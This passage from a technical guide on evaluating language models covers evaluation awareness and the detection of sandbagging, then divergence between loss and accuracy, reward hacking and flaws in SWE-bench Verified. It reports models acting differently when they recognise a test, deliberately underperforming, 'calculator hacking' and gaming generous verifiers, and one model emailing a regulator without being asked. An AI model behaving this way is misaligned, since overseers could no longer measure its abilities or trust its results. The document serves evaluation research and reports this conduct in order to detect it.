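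*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with the suspicion stated in responses from six open models. At the best layer of each model, a probe separated tests from real requests with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of suspicion, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses contained one. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than the correlation for random directions.

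Neither measure shows whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test, so researchers have no labels to check the probes against. Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply these labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words. They then tested whether existing methods could predict the symbol from earlier activations. Across four datasets, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66, and the best version of a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72.

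The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but on only 5% of requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The trained model evidently responded to exam format more than to signs of a safety test. Still, the probes did not reliably detect exam format, which should be one of the easier cues to detect, so a low probe score does not prove that a model was unaware of the evaluation.

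### Comparing test-like and realistic versions of a task

To find out whether evaluation awareness changed a result, an evaluator has to vary how much the task looks like a test and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

As a quick first check, an evaluator can take existing results and compare the questions that look most like tests with the rest. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measured how fine-tuning changed two models' conduct. The change was no smaller on the test-like questions, so he found no sign that evaluation awareness had shaped his results. But test-like questions may also differ from the rest in topic or difficulty, which could hide an effect.

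A proper comparison uses matched versions of the same tasks:

1. Write a test-like and a realistic version of each task. Keep the request, its difficulty, the harm it could cause and the available tools the same. Change only the cues, such as placeholder names or an exam format.
2. Write a control version that rewords the test-like one about as heavily as the realistic one does, but keeps its cues.
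3. Have people check that all three versions ask for the same thing. Then use prompted classification, in separate runs, to check that the model finds the realistic version more like real use and the control about as test-like as the original.
4. Run every version with the same settings. This includes the amount of reasoning, because one of Kaplan's models appeared almost unchanged by harmful fine-tuning until he switched its reasoning off.
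5. Grade the outputs without revealing the version, since a judge may also react to the cues.
6. Compare the realistic version with the control, and both with real use if those data are available.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 8 of 400 test-like runs (2%) and 24 of 400 realistic runs (6%). The gap is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{400} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{400}} = 0.014$$

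That is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

If the model misbehaves in 12 of 400 control runs (3%), one of the four points could be due to rewording alone. The gap between the realistic version and the control is then 3 points, with a standard error of 1.5 and an interval from 0.1 to 5.9. This is still evidence that realism matters, but it is much weaker. If misconduct in the control were 4%, the interval would include zero.

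These calculations treat all runs as independent. If the 400 runs were ten repeats of 40 scenarios, and outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the original gap could rise from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The gap's confidence interval would then include zero. Evaluators should use many scenarios and the paired standard error.

### When the realistic version still looks like a test

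The gap also understates the effect of awareness if the model recognises some of the realistic versions. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, with *T* for the test-like version and *R* for the realistic one. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the rate of misconduct when it recognises a test and *m*<sub>0</sub> the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the versions:

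$$\text{gap} = (r_T - r_R)(m_0 - m_1)$$

If the control had shown no change, realism would explain the whole 4-point gap. In that case, if the model recognised every test-like run as a test and 60% of the realistic ones, the misconduct rate would be 4 / 0.4, or 10 points, lower in recognised runs than in unrecognised ones (2% versus 12%). If the model recognised both versions every time, the gap between versions would be zero however strongly it reacted to being tested.

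This is a serious problem in practice because realistic tests are hard to build. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment for the model being tested. Their method drafts several versions of each step and has a copy of the tested model criticise them and pick the most realistic. They then showed the tested model a test transcript and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the test half the time.

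| Model under test | Standard tests | Improved tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method also reduced stated suspicion, but a model that compared the transcripts could still usually identify the test. In coding tasks, running the model inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

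Telling a model that the situation is real does not replace removing the evaluation cues. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in deployment still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%.

### Why the comparison needs a control

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without an added description of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The first drop alone therefore doesn't show that models behave better when they know they are being watched, because both additions may have made them more cautious.

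Nayan and colleagues also ran identical harmless prompts through the same software. The results differed by only 0.14 points on average, so the software was not the cause. The grading method mattered much more. Grading with a language model showed a significant change in compliance in 21 of 140 combinations of model and description, while searching the responses for keywords showed one in only a single combination.

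Making a test more realistic can also change how serious the request is. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks that differed only in whether the institution was real. For example, one task was to forge a transcript from either Stanford University or "Test University". The reasoning model QwQ-32B carried out 69.7% of the fictional tasks and 36.2% of the real ones, and two other models showed the same pattern. A fictional name makes the task look more like a test, but it also makes the task less harmful, because the university doesn't exist. Either difference could explain the greater compliance.

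The content of Ahlqvist and colleagues' tests changed even more. As the tests became more realistic, harmful requests became less blunt and built up more gradually. Concerning behaviour increased in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but decreased in GPT-5.5. In the standard tests, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly told to stand down and could not reach a person. The realistic tests never combined those three conditions, so the change in its score can't be attributed to awareness.

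### Comparing with real use

Developers can start from real conversations instead of inventing realistic scenarios. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. On all three measures of awareness, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun itself. A new model would have to continue an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that traces of the older model would remain in them.

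The method's predictions can also be checked after release. Across several OpenAI models, predicted rates of misconduct differed from the actual rates by an average factor of 1.75. With WildChat, a public collection of older conversations that outside evaluators can use, the factor was 2.44.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. Even a very large gap between behaviour in a test and in real use is therefore not enough to show evaluation awareness.

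Real-use data also show that some misconduct is rare. At a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000, an evaluator would expect 0.14 cases in 400 runs, and finding none would rule out only rates above about 0.75%. Matched comparisons therefore suit scenarios that provoke misconduct fairly often.

### Steering a model towards or away from awareness

Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change the model's activations. They find a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then shift the activations along it, which is called steering. If the model's behaviour changes, a difference in wording can't be the reason.

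Abdelnabi and Salem did this by editing the model's weights along a direction learned from reasoning that mentioned a test. The table shows how often three models carried out the harmful tasks that named real institutions.

| Model | Unmodified | Steered towards awareness | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

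Steering QwQ and the DeepSeek model toward awareness made them more willing to do harm, perhaps because they treated the task as having no consequences. Qwen3 became much more willing when steered away from awareness, which is consistent with the concern that models behave better when tested. With 150 tasks, the changes of two or three points could be chance. Qwen3's compliance rose whether it was steered toward or away from awareness, so some of the larger increase may have occurred because the edits damaged the model generally. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change in compliance on HarmBench or on their larger set of written requests, where a language model judged the responses.

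Steering in a random direction by the same amount is a good control for general damage to the model. Nayan and colleagues used this control when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers. On 200 harmful requests, steering changed the attack success rate by 7.5 points, making the model safer when they steered it towards real use and less safe when they steered it towards evaluation. Random directions had no such effect. Steering at a single layer did very little in the three other models they tried.

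Steering can also change what a model says, but this does not show that its behaviour would change. Heidari and colleagues scored responses from 0 for no stated awareness to 3 for strategic adaptation, but did not measure behaviour. Steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and by only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B.

All these experiments force an internal change that may be larger than any a real test produces. They are good evidence that awareness can affect behaviour, but an evaluator still needs the matched comparison to estimate how much it affected a particular score.

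### Whether recognition predicts behaviour

According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht and colleagues, 2026), adding remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. The effect may depend on the model and on whether the task gives it a reason to behave differently.

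Nayan and colleagues tested whether six measures of awareness reflect a common ability, using up to 37 open models. The measures included how well a model classified transcripts, how accurate a probe was, and how much the description of a situation changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Models that were better at classifying transcripts changed their compliance less when the description changed, with a correlation of −0.79. Model size did not explain this relationship.

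So a high recognition score is poor evidence that a model behaves differently under test. Among these models, those that were better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less. The other 14 results are less conclusive than they look, because with 32 to 36 models a correlation weaker than about 0.33 would not be significant. Noisy measures also weaken correlations between related abilities. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the most capable ones.

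An evaluator who finds that the model often recognises the evaluation should therefore report this as a reason to run the matched comparison. If the comparison shows no gap, the evaluator should also report how often the model still recognised the realistic version as an evaluation and how large a gap the test could have detected. In the invented example, 400 runs of each version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points.

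### Deliberate underperformance

A model may deliberately give wrong answers in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Models have also used the knowledge that a task is a test to score higher. The studies of steering and framing described above measured misconduct and refusals, so they don't show how common sandbagging is.

The matched comparison also works here, but the evaluator looks for a higher score on the realistic version. Realistic tasks often contain irrelevant detail that makes them harder, which could cancel out the gain. As in the contamination tests, the evaluator can use other models to control for difficulty, provided they have no apparent reason to hide the skill. If their scores fall by 5 points on the realistic version while the suspected model's score rises by 5, the evaluator needs to explain the 10-point difference.

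The pattern of errors can provide further evidence. A weak model usually fails hard items most often, so a model that fails easy items and passes harder ones deserves a closer look. So does a model that does badly only on dangerous subjects and well on harmless questions of similar difficulty. The evaluator should count refusals separately, because a model that openly refuses isn't pretending to lack the skill.

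A model that scores well below chance probably has some information about the right answers. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing would produce about 50 correct answers, and 32 or fewer less than one time in 400. A harness fault, such as an answer key shifted by one option, could also produce such a low score, so the evaluator should rule that out first. Checking for below-chance scores would miss a model that aimed for a mediocre score.

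Another approach leaves the test obvious and changes only the stated consequence of doing well. If a model scores lower when the prompt includes a warning that a high score will lead to restrictions, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the drop. A control prompt should mention an equally serious consequence that doesn't depend on the score, in case the warning itself is distracting.

Evaluators with access to the model's internals can also steer it away from recognising the evaluation and test it again. Steering can damage a model in ways that easily change how often it refuses, but this damage is unlikely to make it better at difficult questions. A clear rise in the score on such questions would therefore be strong evidence that the original result understated the model's ability.

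## When loss and accuracy move apart

When loss diverges from accuracy, a developer should check that both curves come from the same data before looking for a cause.

### Three curves

Developers measure training loss on the text a model learns from, and held-out loss (also called validation loss) and held-out accuracy on data kept out of training. They often compute held-out loss on ordinary web text but accuracy on a benchmark. If the two diverge, the model may be improving on one kind of text and not the other. It helps to compute loss on the benchmark items too, using the probability the model gives each correct answer. If that loss and accuracy still disagree, the difference in data can't be the reason.

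Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing models that split text differently requires a common unit, such as bits per byte. Bits per byte is the total loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of bytes in the text.

### How accuracy and loss can both rise

Loss depends on the model's confidence and accuracy does not, so both can rise together. In this invented example, two checkpoints from the same training run answer ten questions with two options each:

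| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6 | 8 |
| Probability of the right answer on those questions | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the right answer on the others | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Loss | 0.79 | 1.42 |

$$\text{loss}_A = -\frac{6\ln 0.6 + 4\ln 0.3}{10} = 0.79, \qquad \text{loss}_B = -\frac{8\ln 0.95 + 2\ln 0.001}{10} = 1.42$$

Checkpoint B gets more questions right than checkpoint A, but its two mistakes account for 97% of its loss. An item's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right answer. This has no upper limit as *p* approaches zero, so a few very confident errors can outweigh many correct answers. If B had given the right answer a probability of 0.05 on those two questions, its loss would have been 0.64, lower than A's, and its accuracy would still have been 80%.

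A developer can test whether overconfidence explains a high loss by rescaling the probabilities. For each question, the developer divides the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities) by a constant greater than one. This moves every prediction closer to 50% without changing which option is more likely, so accuracy stays the same. Dividing by five changes A's loss to 0.70 and B's to 0.67, so B now has the lower loss. In practice, the developer should choose the constant using items separate from those used to measure the loss. With more than two options, the developer divides the model's raw score for each option by the constant before converting the scores into probabilities.

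### How much accuracy a more confident model needs

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out when choosing the model with the lowest loss will pick the less accurate one. Perplexity always ranks models in the same order as loss. In the simplest case, a model answers two-option questions with accuracy *a* and gives its chosen answer the same probability, *c*, every time:

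$$\text{loss} = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

If a new model has a different confidence, *c*′, setting its loss equal to the old model's gives the accuracy it needs to break even:

$$a' = \frac{\text{old loss} + \ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c') - \ln c'}$$

A hypothetical model that is right 50% of the time and always 60% confident has a loss of 0.71. A successor that is always 90% confident needs 72% accuracy to match that loss. If the successor is right 65% of the time, it is a much better model, but its loss is higher, at 0.87. The accuracy needed to match the old model's loss approaches 100% as the successor's confidence approaches 100%.

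Relying on loss alone can also lead a developer to choose the less accurate model. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.55, while one with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. Choosing the model with the lower loss would sacrifice ten percentage points of accuracy.

Real models are more confident on some questions than others, so the researchers also tested checkpoints from an actual training run. They trained a small model on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On held-out strings from the same range of lengths, lower loss closely matched higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. The experiment covers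 only one small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that loss is least reliable as a guide to accuracy when the test differs from the training data.

### Training loss falls and held-out accuracy falls

Overfitting usually causes this pattern. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens. Held-out loss reached its minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose for the rest of the run.

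Training loss does not show this. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) compared batch sizes, meaning the number of text sequences a model processes between updates, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly trained on 1 billion tokens. Late in training, batches of 16 and 512 both produced a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher held-out loss. Choosing the batch size by training loss would therefore have ruled out 64, which had the lowest held-out loss of the three.

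Training data that doesn't match the benchmark can produce the same pattern. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal documents may lose some of its skill at mathematics without overfitting the documents. To separate the two causes, developers need a held-out sample from the same source as the training data. If loss on that sample rises, the model is overfitting. If the loss keeps falling while benchmark accuracy drops, the training data probably doesn't suit the benchmark. Each document should be entirely in either the training data or the held-out sample. A suspiciously low held-out loss may itself be a sign of contamination.

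Overfitting has several remedies besides stopping earlier. Min found that rearranging the documents into new sequences on every pass lowered the best held-out loss for batches of 512 from 3.124 to 3.064 and moved the best checkpoint from pass 8 to pass 24. Chen, Zhang and colleagues lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841 by replacing a random 15% of the input tokens with other tokens. Neither change is likely to help much if the cause is mismatched data rather than overfitting.

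### Held-out loss rises and accuracy rises

A rising held-out loss does not always mean that a model is getting worse at its tasks. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) provides the clearest evidence. Most of the paper compares ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a text. It also reports that the ordinary models kept improving on benchmarks after their held-out loss had started to rise.

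To find out why, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens and tracked the loss on each option of multiple-choice questions. After the model began to overfit, it gave lower probabilities to right and wrong options alike, so the loss on both rose. The loss rose more on the wrong options, which kept widening the gap between them. As a hypothetical example, the loss on the right option might rise from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on the wrong one rises from 2.4 to 3.4. The model would then be worse at predicting the right answer's exact text but better at telling it from the wrong one. The pattern appeared whether or not the held-out text came from the same source as the training data.

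Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some pieces of text, which raises the loss without changing many of its choices. But benchmark performance did eventually decline in some runs, such as one with 192 passes over 500 million tokens. Larger left-to-right models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse on benchmarks than a 1-billion-parameter model when all were trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens.

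The same divergence occurs in fine-tuning. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained agents on recorded examples of a stronger model doing a task. In 10 of 11 runs, held-out loss was lowest after the first pass, but the checkpoint with the highest success rate always came from the third pass or later. One possible reason is that the loss penalises every departure from the recording, even when the agent's different route would also complete the task. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) found a similar divergence in a much simpler system, a classifier that detects stigma about stuttering in Turkish text. Its held-out loss began to rise early, so the researchers chose the checkpoint by F1, a measure of classification performance, on held-out data.

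To diagnose this pattern, a developer can sort the held-out items by loss and check how much of the total comes from the worst few. The developer can then rescale the model's outputs. If the increase in loss disappears, it came from overconfidence, and the model's rankings are still sound. Overconfidence is still a fault if anyone will use the probabilities, for instance to decide which cases a person should check.

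### Held-out loss falls and accuracy stays flat

A model can improve without changing any of its answers. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.40 while a wrong option stays ahead at 0.60, the item's loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92 and the grade remains 0. The developer can look for hidden progress by computing a margin for each item:

$$\text{margin} = \ln p(\text{right option}) - \ln p(\text{best wrong option})$$

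The model gets an item right when its margin is above zero. If negative margins are moving towards zero, accuracy may rise with further training. If they are not moving, something else is lowering the loss.

That may be what happened in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025), which tested two older model families, OPT and Pythia, in January 2024. On mathematics questions from MMLU, loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 as the models got larger, but accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. Marín concluded that the models had learned to give wrong answers confidently.

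Another possible explanation, if the loss covered only the answer letter, is that the larger models mainly learned to reply with one of the four letters, without learning which was right. Even the best of these models had a loss above 1.39, which is what an even split among the four options would give. A loss of 3.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 4.5% for the right answer, and 2.1 to about 12%. The margin between the probability of the right letter and those of the other three would show whether this explanation is correct.

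Accuracy can also look flat because the benchmark is too small or too hard to show an improvement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared their baseline with seven modified training methods, all of which lowered held-out loss. Average accuracy on five benchmarks also rose, but only from 41.0% to between 41.2% and 43.3%. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best of four endings to a passage, every score was between 25.1% and 26.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The method with the highest average accuracy had only the fourth-lowest loss, but about 2.0 points of its 2.4-point lead over the baseline came from one benchmark, COPA. This evidence is too weak to show that ranking the methods by loss was wrong.

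Small held-out sets cause the same problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses sets of 58 to 129 tasks, so one more success raises the score by 0.8 to 1.7 points. A paired comparison of the two checkpoints shows how large an improvement the test could have missed. The developer should also compare the number of unparsed answers at each checkpoint, since a faulty extraction rule can hide a gain.

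### Loss is low but generated answers are poor

A harness computes loss on a reference answer by giving the model the correct text before each token and recording the probability the model assigns to that token. When the model writes an answer itself, it continues from its own words, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Loss is also averaged over tokens, so one wrong token in a long answer may make the whole answer wrong while barely changing the loss.

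Veličković and colleagues prove that such failures must exist in a broad class of models. The proof concerns a model that copies strings of bits, always choosing the most probable next bit:

1. Suppose the model correctly and confidently copies a string however long it gets.
2. Change one bit of a very long version. In this class of models, two long inputs that differ in only one place lead to almost the same output probabilities.
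3. Because the model was confident, the small change in probabilities does not alter its choice at any step. It writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong.
4. The loss on the changed string is an average over *N* bits. All but one of the terms are almost the same as before. The remaining term is large but limited, because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. After division by *N*, its effect shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

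Suppose a model copies a 1,000-token text and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999. Its average loss per token is 0.0010. If the probability of one correct token drops to 0.001, the average loss rises only to 0.0079 and perplexity from 1.001 to 1.008, but the copy is wrong.

The theorem applies to the design behind most current language models, with common ways of representing word order. It shows that these failures exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. In experiments with a small model and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the researchers compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two converged, while the probability of correctly copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

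Compressed models are a more practical example. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, either by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or by removing some of them (pruning), and often check the result by measuring its perplexity. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity on Wikipedia text with performance on financial tasks for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show average scores.

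| Version | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant (quantised) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (quantised) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (quantised) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (quantised) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (pruned) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (pruned) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Ranking the six compressed versions by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by classification performance. For numerical questions, only GPTQ was out of place. It had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all four sets of numerical questions, which matters to anyone choosing between the two. Perplexity was still a good warning of severe damage, as the results for Wanda show.

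The harness also scored the two kinds of task differently. For classification, it compared the probabilities of the possible labels, while numerical questions required the model to write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. The most heavily damaged pruned model reached this limit on about 45% of questions, compared with fewer than 4% for uncompressed models, usually because it repeated itself or went off topic without giving an answer. Some of the extra damage on numerical questions may therefore come from having to generate text rather than from a loss of numerical skill.

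Scoring the same items by answer probability and by generated answer would separate these effects. If the model gives the right answer the highest probability but doesn't produce it when asked, the fault is in generation. The developer can then read transcripts and count the answers that were cut off by the length limit.

### When held-out loss does predict task performance

The strongest evidence in favour of held-out loss comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (July 2026). Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some on fresh text only and others with extra passes over the same text or paraphrases of it. When they plotted benchmark performance against held-out loss, the runs fell on a single curve, so models with the same loss performed about equally well however they had reached it.

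Small models solve almost none of the problems in benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, so the researchers measured the probability of the reference answers instead of accuracy. This part of the result is less surprising than it sounds, because it compares one kind of loss with another. Average accuracy on five other benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the reading test SQuAD, also followed one curve, and that result is more informative.

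This result may be consistent with Ni and colleagues' finding, because the studies compare different things. Qin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest held-out loss, with stronger regularisation for runs that repeated the data more. This limits the overfitting that Ni and colleagues deliberately allowed to continue. Held-out loss can therefore be useful for comparing well-tuned runs even if it is a poor guide to when a single run has stopped improving. Qin and colleagues' models also vary widely in size, and a curve that separates weak models from strong ones may not correctly rank two models with similar performance.

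The choice of training data can also make loss and accuracy diverge. Qin and colleagues drew all their training and held-out text from one collection. When Ni and colleagues varied the quality of the training data, benchmark results improved with quality, but the medium-quality data gave the lowest held-out loss. Ni and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Alternatively, the medium-quality text may have happened to resemble the held-out text, which came from a different collection.

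Min's results mostly support using held-out loss, with one notable exception. The runs in this table all made 5,722 updates. The last run used DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of the model train separately and periodically combine their changes.

| Training method | Held-out loss | HellaSwag bits per byte | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 | 3.091 | 0.898 | 40.7% |
| Batches of 1,024 | 3.122 | 0.904 | 43.2% |
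| Batches of 1,024 with DiLoCo | 3.128 | 0.903 | 45.8% |

The first run gave the correct endings the highest probability but chose them least often. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain a five-point difference. However, the DiLoCo row contains the best result on each measure from four configurations, which gives it an advantage. The first two rows don't have that problem, and accuracy still rises by 2.5 points between them as loss gets worse.

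Loss also predicts accuracy better on some benchmarks than on others. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compressed models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and measured the correlation between perplexity and accuracy. The strength of the correlation was 0.77 on HellaSwag, 0.75 on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning), 0.45 on WinoGrande and 0.20 on BoolQ.

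Xu suggests several reasons. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the harness compares the probabilities of whole phrases, which is close to what perplexity measures. BoolQ scores depend on a single token, yes or no. WinoGrande's creators removed questions that a model could answer from word patterns alone, so fluency helps less there. These reasons are plausible, but the six benchmarks differ in too many ways to show which one matters most. Developers should check that perplexity tracks accuracy on their task before relying on it.

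### Reward rises in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Like a falling loss, a rising reward can be mistaken for general improvement, because the reward can rise even when the model isn't getting better at new tasks.

The model may be overfitting its training prompts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks that code meets its specification. At the final checkpoint, the reward had risen to 0.752 on the training prompts but fallen to 0.539 on held-out ones. The training figure averages eight attempts per prompt and the held-out figure uses one, but this difference can't explain the gap because averaging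 makes the training figure steadier without raising it.

Alternatively, the reward may be flawed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same starting model with an exact checker and with checkers that were too generous. After 150 steps with the exact checker, the true score on 96 held-out tasks rose from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. With one of the generous checkers, the reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The fall is small enough that some of it could be noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for the 0.273 gap between the reward and the true score.

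Held-out prompts alone would have exposed the problem in the Dafny study but not this one, because the generous checker also scored held-out answers highly. The developer needs to score held-out answers with both the training reward and an independent check. A gap between training and held-out reward suggests overfitting, while a high held-out reward with a poor result on the independent check suggests a flawed reward.

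The risk is greater when a model grades its own work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that training can then raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grader more lenient. Both changes affect the same weights, and nothing in the training favours better answers. In the simplest version of this setup, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps and ended well below its starting level.

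A reward that gives partial credit can also rise before the model completes any more tasks, but this is not necessarily a bad sign. In one experiment in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, almost nothing passed at first and the early reward came from partly finished proofs. The held-out success rate later rose from 3.1% to 68.8%.

### Which curve should choose a checkpoint

The best curve to use is the one that measures performance on tasks closest to how people will use the model. The choice should never rest on training loss and training reward alone, because both can improve through memorisation.

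| Purpose | Curve to use |
|---|---|
| Comparing pretraining runs on the same data | Held-out loss, in bits per byte if the models split text differently |
| Answering questions or carrying out tasks | Accuracy or success rate on held-out tasks, with the model generating its own answers |
| Supplying probabilities that people will act on | Held-out loss on the task itself, after rescaling |
| Reinforcement learning | Held-out score from a check that training did not use as the reward |

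Held-out loss is also the better choice when accuracy is close to chance or there are too few test items to tell the checkpoints apart. Losses from left-to-right and diffusion models are not directly comparable, because diffusion models are trained to minimize a bound on the loss rather than the loss itself.

Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy has its own weakness, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 200 items, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 75%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because checkpoints from one run tend to get the same items right, but the developer still needs separate test items to report the chosen checkpoint's accuracy.

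*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a good design for comparing selection rules. The researchers apply each rule to the same checkpoints with the same number of validation examples, and fix the choice before looking at the test items. One rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss, and another picks the one with the highest accuracy on generated answers. A third, for developers who have questions but no reference answers, picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. This third rule will work poorly if most checkpoints make the same mistakes.

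## When several causes fit the same result

Each test described so far checks for one cause, but a score can have several faults at once, and some may raise it while others lower it. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that developers used to report for almost every major model, is a well-documented example.

### SWE-bench Verified

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) in an open-source Python project. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. Most of those tests come from the project's own fix, which serves as the reference answer.

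In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

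In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not mentioned in the issue. For example, one project had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the task describes only one of them but tests all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

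Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had already reached.

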